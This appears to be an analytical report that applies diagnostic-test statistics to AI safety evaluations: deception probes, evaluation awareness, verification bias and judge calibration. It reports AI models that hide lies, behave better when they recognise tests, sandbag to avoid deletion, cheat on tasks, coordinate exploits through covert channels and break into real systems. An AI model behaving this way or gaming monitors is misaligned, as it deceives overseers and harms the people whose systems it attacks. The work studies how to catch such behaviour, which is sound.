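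Suppose the scores of lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.75 then means the curves are about 0.95 standard deviations apart. The best cut-off, halfway between them, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.68. A cut-off that flags only 1% of honest answers catches only 8% of lies and lowers balanced accuracy to 0.54. This is close to the result for the Apollo probe, which still had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52. The match is only suggestive, because the same assumption predicts a balanced accuracy of about 0.66 for prompted lies, and the probe achieved 0.85.

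An error in earlier work shows how much a probe's sensitivity depends on the cut-off. The Apollo probe was reported to catch at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had set the cut-off using scores for single words and word fragments, although the probe judges whole answers by their average score. Correcting the cut-off reduced sensitivity on one of the original test sets from 96% to 73.2%, even though the probe's ranking of the answers did not change.

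A tester needs examples from a new model to choose a better cut-off for it. Honest answers are enough to set the false alarm rate. But the tester also needs known lies to measure what share the detector catches, and testers rarely have any from a new model.

### Larger models and better probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) later found the same upward trend in more realistic work. The study trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something the model had been told or could be assumed to know. It then gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret harmful task as well, and tested whether the probes could pick out the steps in which an agent worked on the secret task.

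In the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, almost every probe improved with model size, and most had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest models. Probe performance on larger models also depended less on how the researchers phrased the question they asked the agent after each step. Changing this question could alter a probe's AUROC by 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. The nine models came from only three families, so this study has few independent observations too.

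Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried their probes on seven of the organisms from *Did you lie?* and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight and above 0.80 for two more, so the earlier failure was partly due to the particular detectors used. These results still do not give usable error rates, because each organism had its own probe and the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor reading the written reasoning had also flagged. A much simpler method, comparing how strongly the model leaned toward admitting or denying the lie, had about the same median AUROC as one of the best probes.

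The researchers' own model organism shows a limit that a better probe may not overcome. When its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer, it steered the user toward a fictional cloud company and denied doing so, but it behaved normally with free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials with enterprise customers but only 2% with free-tier users, which is no better than chance at a false alarm rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. If a model's harmful persona were inactive during testing, this kind of probe would find nothing.

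### Models that recognize the test

More capable models often notice that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This awareness can make a propensity evaluation less sensitive even if nobody changes the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes half the tests, it will misbehave in 11% of test runs. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognizes 90% of the tests, it will misbehave in only 3.8%. The successor will look almost three times as safe, although it would behave no better in real use.

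Models have become more likely to recognize evaluations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. By the end of 2026, AISI was testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026).

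The rise has not been steady. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness than Sonnet 4.5. But how often a model mentions a test unprompted is a poor measure of how often it recognizes one. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, although it was better at identifying tests. A tester who discarded every transcript that mentioned a test would have discarded fewer from the newer model and might have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

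Anthropic has therefore looked for awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's figures, in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the choices changed. A reader cannot use the 43% to correct the audit's results without knowing the direction and size of the change.

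### Whether recognition changes behavior

Experiments that change what a model thinks about its situation give better evidence than counts of how often it mentions a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task designed to tempt it. It cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

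Such a drop can greatly affect the verdict on the whole model. Suppose a tester runs the task ten times and flags the model if it cheats at least once. A cheating rate of 34% gives a 98% chance of a flag, while a rate of 7% gives only a 52% chance. The tester would almost certainly flag the previous version either way. The 34% may also underestimate how often the model cheats in real use, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line.

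Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across the benchmark that peralice's group is developing, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on a standard programming benchmark task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, and its overall tendency to lie and exploit weak scoring seemed to peralice similar to Opus 5.5's. If so, most of its improvement in honesty on the group's benchmark was specific to recognizable traps.

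Researchers can also directly alter a model's awareness of being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a Claude system card reporting that Anthropic weakened an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Weakening other signals, including random ones chosen as controls, had much smaller effects. This is stronger evidence that awareness had been suppressing some misbehavior, although the altered model still misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally did.

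Models do not always behave better when they recognize an evaluation. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was about. For instance, a model might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work. Such a test loses specificity, in the diagnostic sense, because it flags behavior that would not occur outside the test.

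When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in an evaluation, their behavior did not change significantly. Telling them the correct objective raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The line in the Fable 5.2 experiment also stated that the benchmark measured behavior, so the two results need not conflict. Both fit the idea that a model's guess about what the testers want influences its behavior more than knowing it is being tested.

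A model can also excuse bad behavior by claiming that it is in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation from the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Dismissing such runs would turn true positives into false negatives.

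The effect of recognition on error rates differs between models and tests, so nobody can apply a standard correction. Making tests more like real use can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, uses real conversations with a recent model, stripped of identifying details, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. This gives the new model fewer clues that it is being tested. The method is less useful for high-stakes situations that seldom occur in ordinary conversations.

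### Reasoning that nobody can read

The judge that did best on the trained liars depended on written reasoning, and newer models need less of it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how AISI measured the hardest math problems that models could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the models tested earlier.

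A judge that reads reasoning might therefore be less sensitive with newer models, even though its accuracy rose with capability in *Did you lie?*. The 31 models in that study had no instructions to hide anything in their reasoning. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they find this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its result is only weak evidence of how often models do this unprompted.

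Unwritten reasoning also makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. If a model can recognize that it is being tested without writing this down, its transcripts will look the same as those of a model that never noticed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and that current models still offer a chance to study it directly.

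### When harmless models pass the exam

Capability evaluations can lose specificity as models improve. More capable models score higher on exams in general, whether or not they could help anyone make a weapon. If the cut-off stays the same, more and more harmless models will exceed it.

The following invented example assumes that scores vary around each group's average with a standard deviation of 10 points.

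| Situation | Average of harmless models | Average of dangerous models | Cut-off | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early models | 30 | 70 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Later models, same cut-off | 55 | 85 | 50 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Later models, new cut-off | 55 | 85 | 70 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With the old cut-off, the test flags about two-thirds of the harmless models in the later generation. A new cut-off restores most of the test's accuracy, because dangerous models still score higher than harmless ones. But once both groups score close to 100% (a *ceiling effect*), no cut-off can separate them, and only a harder test will.

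On the virology troubleshooting exam, the expert average of about 22% is a natural cut-off for a warning, and leading models had passed it by mid-2025. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues makes it unlikely that those models give novices a fivefold benefit. If that benefit is the target condition, the cut-off probably gave false positives for that generation of models.

Later models score around 60%, further above the expert line. A regulator cannot use a rule that flags all of them to decide which ones need more attention. Some of these models may be dangerous, but a score above the expert line is no longer evidence of it. Models can still score higher on the exam, unlike on OpenAI's benchmark of attacks on known security flaws, where Astra got a perfect score. A higher cut-off on the exam might therefore work, but nobody knows where to put it, because there are no laboratory results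 for a model known to be dangerous.

Testers have responded by moving from exams to trials with experts, which are harder to saturate but may have no clear cut-off. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one such trial with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

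Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's next biological risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody has said what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without a cut-off stated in advance, nobody can say which results count as positive, so such a trial has no sensitivity or specificity. It also becomes easy to accept a series of small increases because each looks too modest to matter.

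Sandbagging can also make capability tests less sensitive. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

### Detection that depends on the level of danger

If both error rates shift as models improve, a single sensitivity figure won't hold for later models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model in which the detection rate depends on how dangerous the capability is. Under that model, a test's published sensitivity is an average over the levels of danger that existed when it was measured. As models become more capable, more of them reach levels of danger at which nobody has measured the detection rate.

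One set of simulations shows two ways testing can fail. Testers may underestimate how dangerous current models are, or they may notice too late that a model has crossed a threshold. Uncertainty about how quickly capabilities will grow and competition between AI companies both make these failures more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how a lower chance of detection delays regulation. Suppose that the danger of the leading model rises by one level between rounds of testing, and that a regulator wants to act at level 4. If each round has a 90% chance of detecting that a model has reached level 4, the average delay is about 0.1 rounds. If the chance is 30%, the regulator goes on believing that no model has reached level 4 for an average of 2.3 rounds, and by then the leading model has passed level 6.

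This calculation assumes that each round of testing has an independent chance of detecting a dangerous model. But if testers miss a model because it recognizes their tests, they will probably miss it again when they repeat them, and they may miss its successors for the same reason. More frequent testing would then shorten the delay much less than calculated. The detection rate may also fall as danger rises, since a more capable model can be better at recognizing tests and at reasoning without writing anything down. Bova and colleagues' model can represent such a decline, but someone would have to measure the detection rate at each level of danger, and evaluators have no confirmed cases at the highest levels.

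## Verification bias and which models get a full check

Confirmed cases of dangerous AI behavior are scarce partly because people mostly look for them where a test has already detected a possible problem. If a monitor flags a transcript, somebody reads it closely, but most unflagged transcripts stay unread. Doctors do much the same when they order a biopsy only for patients with an abnormal scan. Anyone who estimates the scan's accuracy from only the biopsied patients will get the wrong answer, however reliable the biopsy is.

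### Partial and differential verification

*Partial verification* means that only some of the people tested get the reference standard. It causes bias when the test result influences who gets the reference standard and the study leaves out everyone else. Most of the people left out have tested negative. The study therefore loses false negatives from the few who are sick, which makes sensitivity look too high, and true negatives from the others, who are healthy, which makes specificity look too low.

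Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example, a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had their appendix removed. The pain was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, which makes it look worthless as a sign. But surgeons rarely operated on a child who did not have this pain, so these figures mainly reflect how surgeons chose their patients.

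*Differential verification* means that everyone is checked, but people who test positive tend to get a different check from people who test negative. In the study behind the elbow example, all 647 adults who could not straighten the arm had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray and the other 253 were only followed up. The X-rays found fractures in two of the 58 (3.5%), and the follow-up found problems in three of the 253 (1.2%). These counts are small, but if the two groups were alike, the follow-up missed about two-thirds of the fractures. The study counted people with missed fractures as correct negatives, which made both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

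An AI company would make the same mistake if it investigated every model its tests flagged but assumed a cleared model was harmless because nobody had complained. Complaints are a weak reference standard. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two break-in victims Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

Unlike a spectrum effect, verification bias makes the figure wrong even for the population in which researchers measured it. Fully checking every case would remove the bias, but the result would still apply only to that mix of cases.

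### The Begg and Greenes correction

The statisticians Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for partial verification in 1983. Suppose a test flags N₊ cases and clears N₋. Reviewers check some of each and find that a share *a* of the flagged cases they checked are bad, and a share *b* of the cleared ones. The correction applies these shares to all the cases, whether or not anyone checked them:

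Corrected sensitivity = N₊a / (N₊a + N₋b)

Corrected specificity = N₋(1 − b) / [N₋(1 − b) + N₊(1 − a)]

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction applies the biopsied patients' cancer rates to everyone with the same scan result, which gives an estimated 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. Sensitivity then falls to 67/117, or 57%, and specificity rises to 91%. In a real breast cancer study, reported in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration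 cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the sensitivity of a needle test from 97% to 86%.

The method assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the choice of which ones to check does not depend on their true status. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers cannot test this assumption from the data, because they do not know the true status of the unchecked cases.

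The assumption can easily fail for transcripts. If reviewers open unflagged transcripts because something else about them looked odd, *b* will be too high and the corrected sensitivity too low. If they skip very long transcripts, and models misbehave more often in long runs, *b* will be too low and the corrected sensitivity too high. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

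De Groot and colleagues suggest *multiple imputation* when researchers have recorded what guided their choice of which cases to check fully. This method fills in each missing verdict several times with plausible values predicted from everything known about the case, then combines the results. It can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded.

### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 screens 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. Reviewers read everything it flags and a random 1% of the rest.

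| | Bad | Harmless | Total | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 99 | 159 | 159 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,801 | 9,841 | 98 |

The 98 unflagged transcripts in the sample include 0.4 bad ones on average, so sensitivity among the reviewed transcripts appears to be 60/60.4, or 0.99, and specificity 98/197, or 0.50. A developer relying on these figures would conclude that the monitor catches nearly every bad transcript but also flags half of the harmless ones. It actually misses 40% of the bad transcripts and rarely flags a harmless one.

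The correction counts each of the 98 as about 100 unflagged transcripts. Averaged over many samples, this gives the right number of missed transcripts, 40. But a single sample can only contain a whole number of missed transcripts, so its estimate is either zero or a multiple of about 100.

| Missed transcripts in the sample | Chance | Estimated total missed | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
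| 0 | 67% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 27% | 100 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 5% | 201 | 0.23 |

Two in three samples contain no missed transcript, so their corrected sensitivity is 1.00. No possible sample gives a figure close to 0.60. Even the average is 0.78, because the many samples at 1.00 raise it.

Cronin and Vickers found this problem in published research. One study of a test for human papillomavirus gave the reference standard to 122 of its 435 participants, found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have reduced that to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% got the reference standard. After correction, these studies measured the test's overall accuracy about as precisely as a fully checked study of 100 people.

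### Where AI testing checks only the positives

Staged testing creates verification bias by design. An evaluator gives every model a cheap screen, such as an exam, and runs an expensive trial only on models that score above a cut-off. This saves money, but nobody learns how many dangerous models the screen cleared. For example, the models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came from a generation that had already beaten experts on written virology tests. The trial could therefore reveal false positives on those tests, but no false negatives. A better trial also can't recover the dangerous models that the screen misses. If the screen catches 70% of dangerous models and the trial confirms 90% of those, the two together catch 63%.

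Anthropic's two-stage search for further break-ins had the same weakness. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the first stage looked only for signs of internet access, and about 98% of the 481 million transcripts never got the second check. The search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. However, known cases are probably easier to find than unknown ones, and the first stage would have missed serious misconduct that left no trace of internet access.

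Everyday monitoring has the same structure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human, so which cases the human looks at depends on the classifier.

Reviewers who rely on such alerts can miss an important case. One monitor would have missed Anthropic's most worrying break-in. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

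How closely anyone checks a model also depends on access. Outside researchers can study the internal activity of open-weight models without asking permission, and the lie-detector studies by Cooney and colleagues and by Hollinsworth and colleagues both used such models. With closed models, outsiders see only what the company allows. People may therefore confirm more faults in an open model only because they could examine it more closely. Weighting by test result does not correct for this, because the difference comes from who had access.

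### A study of cheating

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AISI examined its own hacking tests and faced several of these problems. AISI counted a model as cheating if the model acted outside the scope of the task or broke the rules to reach its goal by a shortcut. An AI monitor read the full record of each run. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. Every model tried to cheat in some runs.

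AISI describes its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The counts are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more attempts than it wrongly flags. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, the monitor flags 159 although only 100 are bad, so its raw count is too high. Whether AISI's counts are lower bounds therefore depends on how well it dealt with false alarms.

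Testing the monitor on cheating that people found by hand is better than checking only what it flags, if they found those examples without its help. But people are more likely to notice blatant cheating than subtle cheating, so the monitor's miss rate on these examples is probably lower than its true miss rate.

Asking the models about their behavior cannot replace checking it. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The reasoning analysis left out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because the institute did not have full access to their reasoning.

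For its published capability results, the institute also reviews transcripts by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. It says this slows its evaluations, and worries that pressure to keep up with new releases will make thorough checking difficult.

A security alert, by contrast, revealed one of the most striking attempts. A model working on an accidentally impossible task had set off the alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

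### How the 2026 incidents came to light

According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI also discovered serious misbehavior only after it caused an outage. Models in training that had received impossible tasks had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel. They later used it while breaking into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, 2026. It had seen a true positive weeks earlier but had not followed it up far enough.

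That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, starting on July 23. By the next day it had identified three break-ins among 141,006 evaluation runs, the earliest from April. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed one set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic therefore found the earliest of the first three about three months after it happened and the fourth after about seven months, and no evaluation result had prompted either discovery.

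Earlier tests had found signs of recklessness but had not shown how far it could go. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. On February 11, before Anthropic knew about it, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the company's view that the risk from the model's own actions was low but not negligible. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the same assessment on two milder signs of recklessness, unauthorized emails and the aggressive collection of authentication tokens. Anthropic later explained that it had never run a test in which a hacking exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

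Anthropic also took a long time to find a less serious incident. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police in early October.

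This model had earlier done very well on an evaluation that checks for behavior such as blackmail. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on it. The false tip doesn't show that this result was wrong, because an incident is a false negative only for a test that was meant to detect that kind of behavior. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, which would make this a different target condition from blackmail.

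### Why incidents do not give a miss rate

The break-ins prove that Anthropic's audits have a sensitivity below 100%, but not how far below. Calculating the sensitivity requires the number of bad models the audits caught as well as the number they missed. A list of incidents that the audits missed leaves out the models they caught, so it would give a sensitivity of zero for any test, just as a study of only flagged cases would give 100%.

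Incidents can at least provide an upper limit on the audits' sensitivity. Suppose audits correctly flagged 20 models, and incidents later exposed four that the audits had cleared. Sensitivity would then be at most 20/24, or 0.83, and each undiscovered miss would lower it further.

Dividing incidents by runs can still give a misleading rate. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because the model could have obtained internet access, but in many of them it may have had no working connection or no reason to leave the exercise. The rate could be far higher among runs where the model had both a connection and a reason to leave.

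Companies also differ in how hard they look for incidents and how readily they publish them. Bot Mutiny notes that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. A company with no known incidents may have safer models or may not have searched its transcripts.

After an incident, a company can build a test that would have caught it. Anthropic recreated the break-ins in simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The test clearly detects Mythos 5's behavior, but because its designers modeled it on that behavior, it provides little evidence about whether it would detect misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

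### Checking a random sample of the negatives

The most direct remedy is to give a random sample of cleared cases the full check. Random selection satisfies the assumption behind the Begg and Greenes correction. Reviewers should not know which cases the monitor flagged, just as the clinicians in *Beyond Simulations* did not see the AI judge's verdicts.

Doctors often cannot do this. De Groot and colleagues give the example of cancer scans: if the scan shows nothing, a surgeon has nowhere to take a biopsy. Some reference tests are also too dangerous for people who are probably healthy. Reading another transcript harms nobody, but the amount of reading rises quickly. The table shows what the reviewers in the example would need to read.

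| Share of unflagged transcripts reviewed | Number to read | Chance of finding no missed case | Corrected sensitivity in at least 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 67% | 0.23 to 1.00 |
| 10% | 984 | about 1% | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| 25% | 2,460 | almost zero | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| 100% | 9,841 | zero | 0.60 |

A 10% sample requires reading six times as many transcripts as the monitor flagged, and the result is still imprecise. Reviewers can get a somewhat more precise estimate by sampling more heavily from the transcripts that came closest to being flagged, as long as they adjust for each transcript's chance of selection. Suppose the most suspicious tenth of the unflagged transcripts contains 30 of the 40 missed ones. If reviewers split 984 readings equally between that tenth and the rest, the standard error of the estimated number missed falls from 19 to 14. Most of the remaining uncertainty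 comes from the ten missed transcripts in the rest. Reviewers still have to sample there, because a case like the Mythos 5 break-in could be among them.

For Anthropic's large search, a random 1% of the transcripts that the first stage passed over would be about 4.7 million, which would increase the 9.2 million that Claude had to read by roughly half. A much smaller sample could show whether misses were common, but if there were only a handful among hundreds of millions of transcripts, it would almost certainly include none of them. Claude's verdicts would also need checking, since an AI reviewer is a fallible reference standard.

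Random checks on whole models are harder still. A full check might mean an uplift trial lasting months, or an outside investigation like the one METR agreed to conduct into the Claude break-ins, which was to run for at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. Suppose one in ten of the models a screen clears is dangerous, and a company fully investigates a random fifth of the cleared models. On average, it would find one dangerous model for every 50 the screen cleared.

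## Reusing measured error rates on a new model

Even a thorough check of cleared transcripts measures a monitor's error rates only for the models that produced those transcripts. A developer can run the monitor on a new model immediately but usually has few or no confirmed cases from it, so the developer has to reuse the old error rates to estimate how often the new model misbehaves. Most research on reusing error rates concerns *AI judges*, models that grade other models' answers, because researchers can compare their verdicts with human labels or an answer key.

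### The transport assumption

Let Z be 1 if an answer is bad and 0 if it is good, let T be the judge's verdict, and let M be the model that wrote the answer. The borrowed error rates are right if, for the old models and the new one alike,

P(T | Z, M) = P(T | Z)

The *transport assumption* is that once we know whether an answer is bad, knowing which model wrote it does not help predict the verdict. The second premise of the transfer argument depends on this assumption.

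Reusing measured error rates assumes that the new model's bad answers are as easy to recognize as the old models' bad answers, and that its good answers are as hard to mistake for bad ones. The assumption can hold even if the new model gives bad answers far more or far less often. But if its bad answers are subtler, sensitivity falls, as the weighted-average formula implies. The assumption also failed for the lie detectors whose cut-offs no longer suited models trained to lie.

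Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, defend the assumption by arguing that evaluators normally use the same judge with the same instructions throughout. But the judge's error rates also depend on the text it is given. They acknowledge that differences in the length or style of answers, or in the type of prompt, could make the assumption false.

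### Correcting for known errors

If the assumption holds, the developer can work back from the share of answers the judge flags, p, to the share that are really bad, θ. The flags consist of bad answers that the judge caught and good answers that it wrongly flagged:

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It subtracts the false positive rate from the observed positive rate, then divides by Youden's J.

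Suppose a judge had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 each on earlier models, and 5% of a new model's answers are bad. If those rates hold for the new model, the judge correctly flags 4.5% of all answers and wrongly flags another 9.5%, or 14% in total. The estimator gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, which is 5%.

This works however common bad answers were in the *calibration set*, the labeled answers used to measure the judge's error rates. Reusing predictive values works only if bad answers were as common in that set as they are among the new model's answers. If half of the calibration set was bad, 90% of the flagged answers in it were bad, as were 10% of the cleared ones. Applying these shares to the new model gives 0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.10, or 21%, about four times the true figure.

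Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator stays valid when the calibration and test sets differ only in their share of correct answers. In their simulation, half of the test answers were correct, while the share in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. The estimator remained accurate, but three alternatives that assume the same share in both sets did not.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found the same in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using 9,999 real comparisons between chatbot answers. They varied the balance of outcomes in the calibration set and kept it fixed in the test set. The estimator's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while their own method, which uses the judge's score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, was off by up to 14 points. But their method was more precise when the two sets had the same balance.

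Both experiments changed only the proportion of right and wrong answers. They confirm that the correction works if the judge's error rates stay the same, but they cannot show that those rates will stay the same on a new model.

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on six chatbots using real human votes, and it brought the estimated win rates closer to the truth for all six. However, the calibration labels for each chatbot came from its own comparisons, which is called *model-specific calibration*. A developer who borrows error rates from an older model is using *shared calibration*, which is riskier.

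### When the error rates change

In each row of this table, 5% of the new model's answers are bad, and the developer applies the old figures of 0.90 and 0.90.

| Judge's real sensitivity / specificity on the new model | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.90 | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.90 / 0.80 | 23.5% | 17% |
| 0.50 / 0.90 | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.00 / 0.80 | 24.0% | 17.5% |

A modest fall in specificity more than triples the estimate, while a large fall in sensitivity halves it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for the error:

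Error = [θ(Se_new − Se_old) − (1 − θ)(Sp_new − Sp_old)] / J_old

With θ at 5%, a one-point change in specificity moves the estimate 19 times as far as a one-point change in sensitivity. The fall in sensitivity may still be more dangerous, because it makes the model look twice as safe as it is.

The developer sees only the share of answers the judge flags. A share of 23.5% could mean that 17% of the answers are bad and the judge works as before, or that 5% are bad and the judge now raises more false alarms. Running the judge on more answers gives a more precise estimate of the share flagged but does not show which explanation is right. The developer can therefore use the old error rates to correct for a change in prevalence, but needs new labels to correct for a change in the error rates.

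With the old error rates, the judge should flag between 10% of answers, if all are good, and 90%, if all are bad. Occasionally the share flagged falls well outside this range, which shows that the rates have changed. A share inside the range does not show that they have stayed the same.

The estimate can be imprecise even if the transport assumption holds. If the calibration set had 100 good and 100 bad answers, the estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, however many answers the judge graded. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 5,000 labeled good answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the margin also grows as J shrinks.

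### Two judges and two models

Fiedler measured how much error rates differ between two real models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. He chose these small models because they performed similarly. They answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler checked their decisions against the benchmark's answer key.

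Fiedler simulated the arrival of a new model by measuring the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then applying those rates to both models' answers to the rest. The differences below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
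| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

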